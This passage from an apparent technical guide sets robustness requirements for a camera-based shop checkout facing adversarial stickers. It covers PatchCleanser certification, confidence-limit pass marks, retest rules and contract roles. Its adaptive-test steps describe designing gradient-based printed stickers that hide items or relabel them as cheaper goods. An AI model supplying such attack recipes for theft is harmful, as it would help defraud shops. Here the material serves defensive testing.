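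Patch removal matches the attacker, and its fastest versions are quick enough, but the evidence that it works is questionable. Zheng and colleagues attribute the resistance of some removers to large or random models, which make an adaptive attack hard to optimise. Testers broke earlier defences with the same properties once they found better gradients. Most removers also did little against patches designed to look natural. SAC, for example, left average precision practically unchanged at 73.5 under one such attack. A remover might also erase the bold printed patterns that cover grocery packaging. In tests with printed patches, PAD similarly mistook people for patches.

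That leaves PatchCleanser, whose proof holds for any sticker pattern, however much the attacker knows. It needs a maximum sticker size, which the threat model gives, and a classifier trained on masked pictures, which the model developer can provide. For a sticker 71 pixels wide and six mask positions per side, each mask is 96 pixels wide and hides 18% of the picture, which makes classification difficult. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture. A fixed camera and familiar goods should make the task easier, but only a test on the shop's own goods can show by how much.

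### Floors for the checkout

The values below are illustrative. Another shop would choose different ones based on its prices, its losses from theft and the number of staff on hand.

| Measure | Illustrative pass mark | Items tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Lower 95% limit of at least 98% | 5,000 items without stickers |
| Robust accuracy | Lower 95% limit of at least 80% | 1,000 products with stickers |
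| Clean-accuracy cost | Upper 95% limit of at most 1 point | The same 5,000 items, with and without the defence |
| Time to answer | At most 1 second for the slowest item | All items |
| Certified accuracy | Reported, with no floor | 1,000 photographs without stickers |

The floor for clean accuracy is much higher than the floor for robust accuracy because honest customers far outnumber attackers. If the checkout handles 10,000 items a day and 20 of them carry an adversarial sticker, one point of clean accuracy adds about 100 correct answers a day, while one point of robust accuracy adds 0.2. A successful attack may cost the shop more than an ordinary mistake, but it is very unlikely to cost 500 times as much.

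The limit on lost clean accuracy rules out a defence that lowers a good model's accuracy too much. For example, a classifier that scores 99.5% alone and 98.4% with the defence could meet the clean floor despite losing more than a point. The comparison must use the same network without the defence, as in VanillaBench's matched comparisons, and preferably the same photographs. Suppose the defence turns 40 of the 5,000 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net loss is 0.6 points, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.9, so the defence passes.

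An item counts as an error unless the checkout identifies it correctly, so a refusal to identify an item is also an error. Evaluation software can fail to count these refusals. HEART's tutorial warns that the tool's evaluation leaves out adversarial samples that the detector catches, and displays a robust accuracy of 1 if the detector catches them all.

The requirement sets no minimum accuracy for locating adversarial patches, because locating them more accurately does not necessarily stop more attacks. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

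### 830 out of 1,000, and 166 out of 200

To allow for chance in the placement of the stickers, the requirement applies the floor to the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval. For a measured accuracy p on n items, the usual approximation is

lower limit = p − 1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n )

If the checkout identifies 830 of 1,000 products correctly under attack, p is 0.83 and the square root is 0.0119. The lower limit is 0.83 − 0.023, or about 80.7%, and the checkout passes. If it identifies 166 of 200 products correctly, p is again 0.83 but the square root is 0.0266. The lower limit is about 77.8%, and the checkout fails.

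The second checkout may be as good as the first, but 200 items are too few to show it. It would have needed 170 correct answers (85%) to pass, while a test of 1,000 items requires only 824 (82.4%). A model whose true robust accuracy is 83% would pass about 70% of the time with 1,000 items and about a quarter of the time with 200. This gives the supplier a reason to pay for a larger test. If the rule compared 83% directly with 80%, the supplier would benefit from a smaller one. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) sets no minimum sample size, so the contract must set one.

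The requirement should also name the formula for the interval, because the choice could change the verdict in a closer case. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and for accuracies near 100%, gives 80.5% and 77.2% here, and the verdicts stay the same.

These formulas assume that the results are independent, but results from video frames are not. Suppose a tester films 40 items and takes 25 frames of each, again giving 1,000 pictures. If results for frames of the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the sample carries as much information as 1,000/(1 + 24 × 0.5), or about 77, independent pictures. If 83% are correct, the lower limit drops to about 75%. The checkout's test avoids this problem by counting one result for each of the 1,000 products.

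The shop could also apply the same floor separately to its 100 most expensive products, which would require at least 87 of them to pass.

### The adaptive test

The tester works from the actual model and defence program, with the following steps:

1. Photograph all 1,000 products without stickers and run the defence's mask check on each photograph. This gives the certified accuracy and a list of the products that fail the check.
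2. Design three stickers for each product, using the model's gradients and the full defence. One aims for an empty tray, one for a cheaper product that has proved an easy target, and one for any wrong answer with a natural-looking pattern. For products that failed the check, aim at the pairs of masks under which the model was already wrong.
3. Vary the angle, position, brightness and contrast during the design, and keep to colours that the printer can reproduce, as Na and colleagues did.
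4. Print the stickers and place each one on the real item, at a position and angle drawn at random from those on which the attack works best, in both the brightest and the dimmest light the shop uses.
5. Repeat with a random print of the same size.
6. Count a product as correct only if the checkout identifies it correctly under all three adversarial stickers and in both lights.

The random print separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the label. If the classifier misidentifies a product with both prints, it needs more training on masked pictures, and a better defence against patterns would not help.

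A certificate covers one photograph of a product, and the product lies slightly differently in each one, so the tester also has to put stickers on certified products. If a certified product fails, the tester should find out why. The sticker may have covered more than 71 pixels, its glare or shadow may have spread beyond the mask, or the defence program may contain an error.

Testing every camera angle would take too long, so the tester should concentrate on the angles where defences do worst. When Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches, these were the angles within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

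The contract also needs a rule for when to stop testing. For example, the tester might stop when two further rounds of attack design have each lowered robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. The test report should describe the failed attacks too.

### Records and repeat tests

The tester must keep enough records for another laboratory to repeat the test and recalculate the result. These should include the dated threat model and pass marks, the exact weights and software versions, the numerical precision, and the camera and light settings. They should also include the sticker files, details of the printer and paper, the attack programs, every photograph with the checkout's output, and the calculation of the confidence limits.

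A passing result applies only to the product as tested, so the requirement lists the changes that end it.

| Change | What the tester repeats |
|---|---|
| Retraining, including training to add products | The whole test, with newly designed stickers |
| Lower numerical precision, or a new chip or software library | The clean test and the saved photographs, then new stickers designed on both the old and the converted model |
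| A new camera, tray, camera height or lighting | The calculation of the sticker's size in pixels, then the sticker test |
| New packaging | The clean and sticker tests for the products affected |
| A new rule for combining photographs or other sensor readings | The test of the whole checkout |
| A newly published attack on patch masking or on checkouts | An adaptive test that includes the new attack |

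When the precision changes, rerunning the saved photographs is a quick check for anything that has broken, but passing it doesn't prove that the converted model is safe. If rounding has masked the new model's gradients, it helps to test the model with stickers designed on the old one.

The product does not show when a new attack has been published, so somebody has to look for new attacks. The contract might require a search every three months and a written decision within 30 days on whether an attack applies to the product. The shop can send more items to its staff to check until the repeat test is finished.

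### When no defence meets every floor

PatchCleanser may well fail here. The sticker takes up 10% of the picture, and on ImageNet the loss of clean accuracy for an 8% patch could have been as much as 4.8 points, far above the limit of 1. The parties can change the checkout, but they should not lower the floors, which they derived from the shop's needs.

Raising the camera is a cheap first step. At 120 centimetres, with a lens that still frames the tray, a sticker on a tall item appears only 14% larger than one on the tray. This reduces the budget from 71 pixels to 61, or from 10% of the picture to about 7%, and the masks shrink accordingly.

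A scale under the tray gives more protection, because the checkout can stop and call for help if the model reports an empty tray while the scale shows 700 grams. This counters hiding, which was by far the easiest attack in the mock shop. To get past the scale, a thief needs a sticker that makes the model mistake the item for a particular cheaper product of nearly the same weight, and making the model see a chosen product was the hardest attack. The scale also helps against attacks that use several stickers or a printed sleeve, which PatchCleanser's guarantee excludes.

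The case for the scale rests on reasoning, because Na and colleagues mention weight sensors but don't test them. They also report that Amazon replaced the weight sensors and depth cameras in its unmanned shops with ordinary cameras in 2023 to save money. One scale at a checkout presumably costs much less than sensors on every shelf. The builder can estimate how useful the scale would be by counting, for each product on the price list, the cheaper products whose weight is within the scale's tolerance. There may be a dozen for a 500-gram bag of coffee and none for a bottle of whisky.

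The scale also affects how the checkout should combine several photographs of an item. Suppose it takes five, and a sticker hides the item in 70% of photographs or changes its label in 10%, independently in each photograph.

| Rule | Hiding succeeds | Changing the label succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 70% | 10% |
| Accept a product seen in any of the five | 17% | 41% |
| Accept the answer given by at least three of the five | 84% | 0.9% |

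Without a scale, the builder can make one attack harder only by making the other easier, as the cars' stored detections made hiding harder and fake signs easier. With a scale to catch hiding, the majority rule is clearly better. The real gain will be smaller, because a sticker that fools one photograph tends to fool the next. Using five photographs also multiplies the defence's running time by five.

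Staff can check the remaining doubtful cases, such as a weight that does not match or a picture whose predicted label changes between PatchCleanser's masks. If 1% of 10,000 daily items need a 20-second check, this takes 33 minutes a day. ISO's draft accepts such organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, and the assessment can then cover whether the system hands over to an operator when it should. The tester should therefore run the sticker test on the complete checkout, with staff who do not know which items carry stickers.

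The requirement then needs two figures, one for the model and one for the whole checkout. If the model identifies 750 of 1,000 attacked products correctly, and the scale or the staff stop 200 of the other 250, the model's robust accuracy is 75% and the checkout as a whole handles 95% correctly. The model still misses its floor, so the shop may accept the complete checkout only if, before the test, the contract set a separate floor for the checkout and a limit on how many honest customers it delays.

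### Model developer, system builder and tester

The system builder, who sells the complete checkout, is best placed to write the threat model, because the scale, the shop's staff and the height of the camera all affect it. The builder agrees the floors with the shop, keeps the records and decides when a change requires a new test.

The model developer trains the classifier on masked pictures and supplies the weights, the defence program and an undefended version of the same network. The undefended version is needed to measure how much accuracy the defence loses on unattacked pictures. The developer must also tell the builder about every retraining and conversion, including those meant only to make the model faster. If the developer will not release the weights, the tester has to attack a copy trained on the model's outputs, and should report that this attack was weaker than the threat model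 assumes.

The tester designs the adaptive attack and should have had no part in building the defence. The tester's pay should not depend on the verdict, and neither of the other parties should choose the stickers. The tester does not set the floors but can refuse a test that is too small to show whether the defence meets them.

The contract should also settle who pays for repeat tests. Whoever makes a change can reasonably pay for the test it requires. No party to the contract causes a newly published attack, so the parties have to agree in advance how to share the cost of testing against one. Otherwise, each will have a reason to decide that the attack does not apply.
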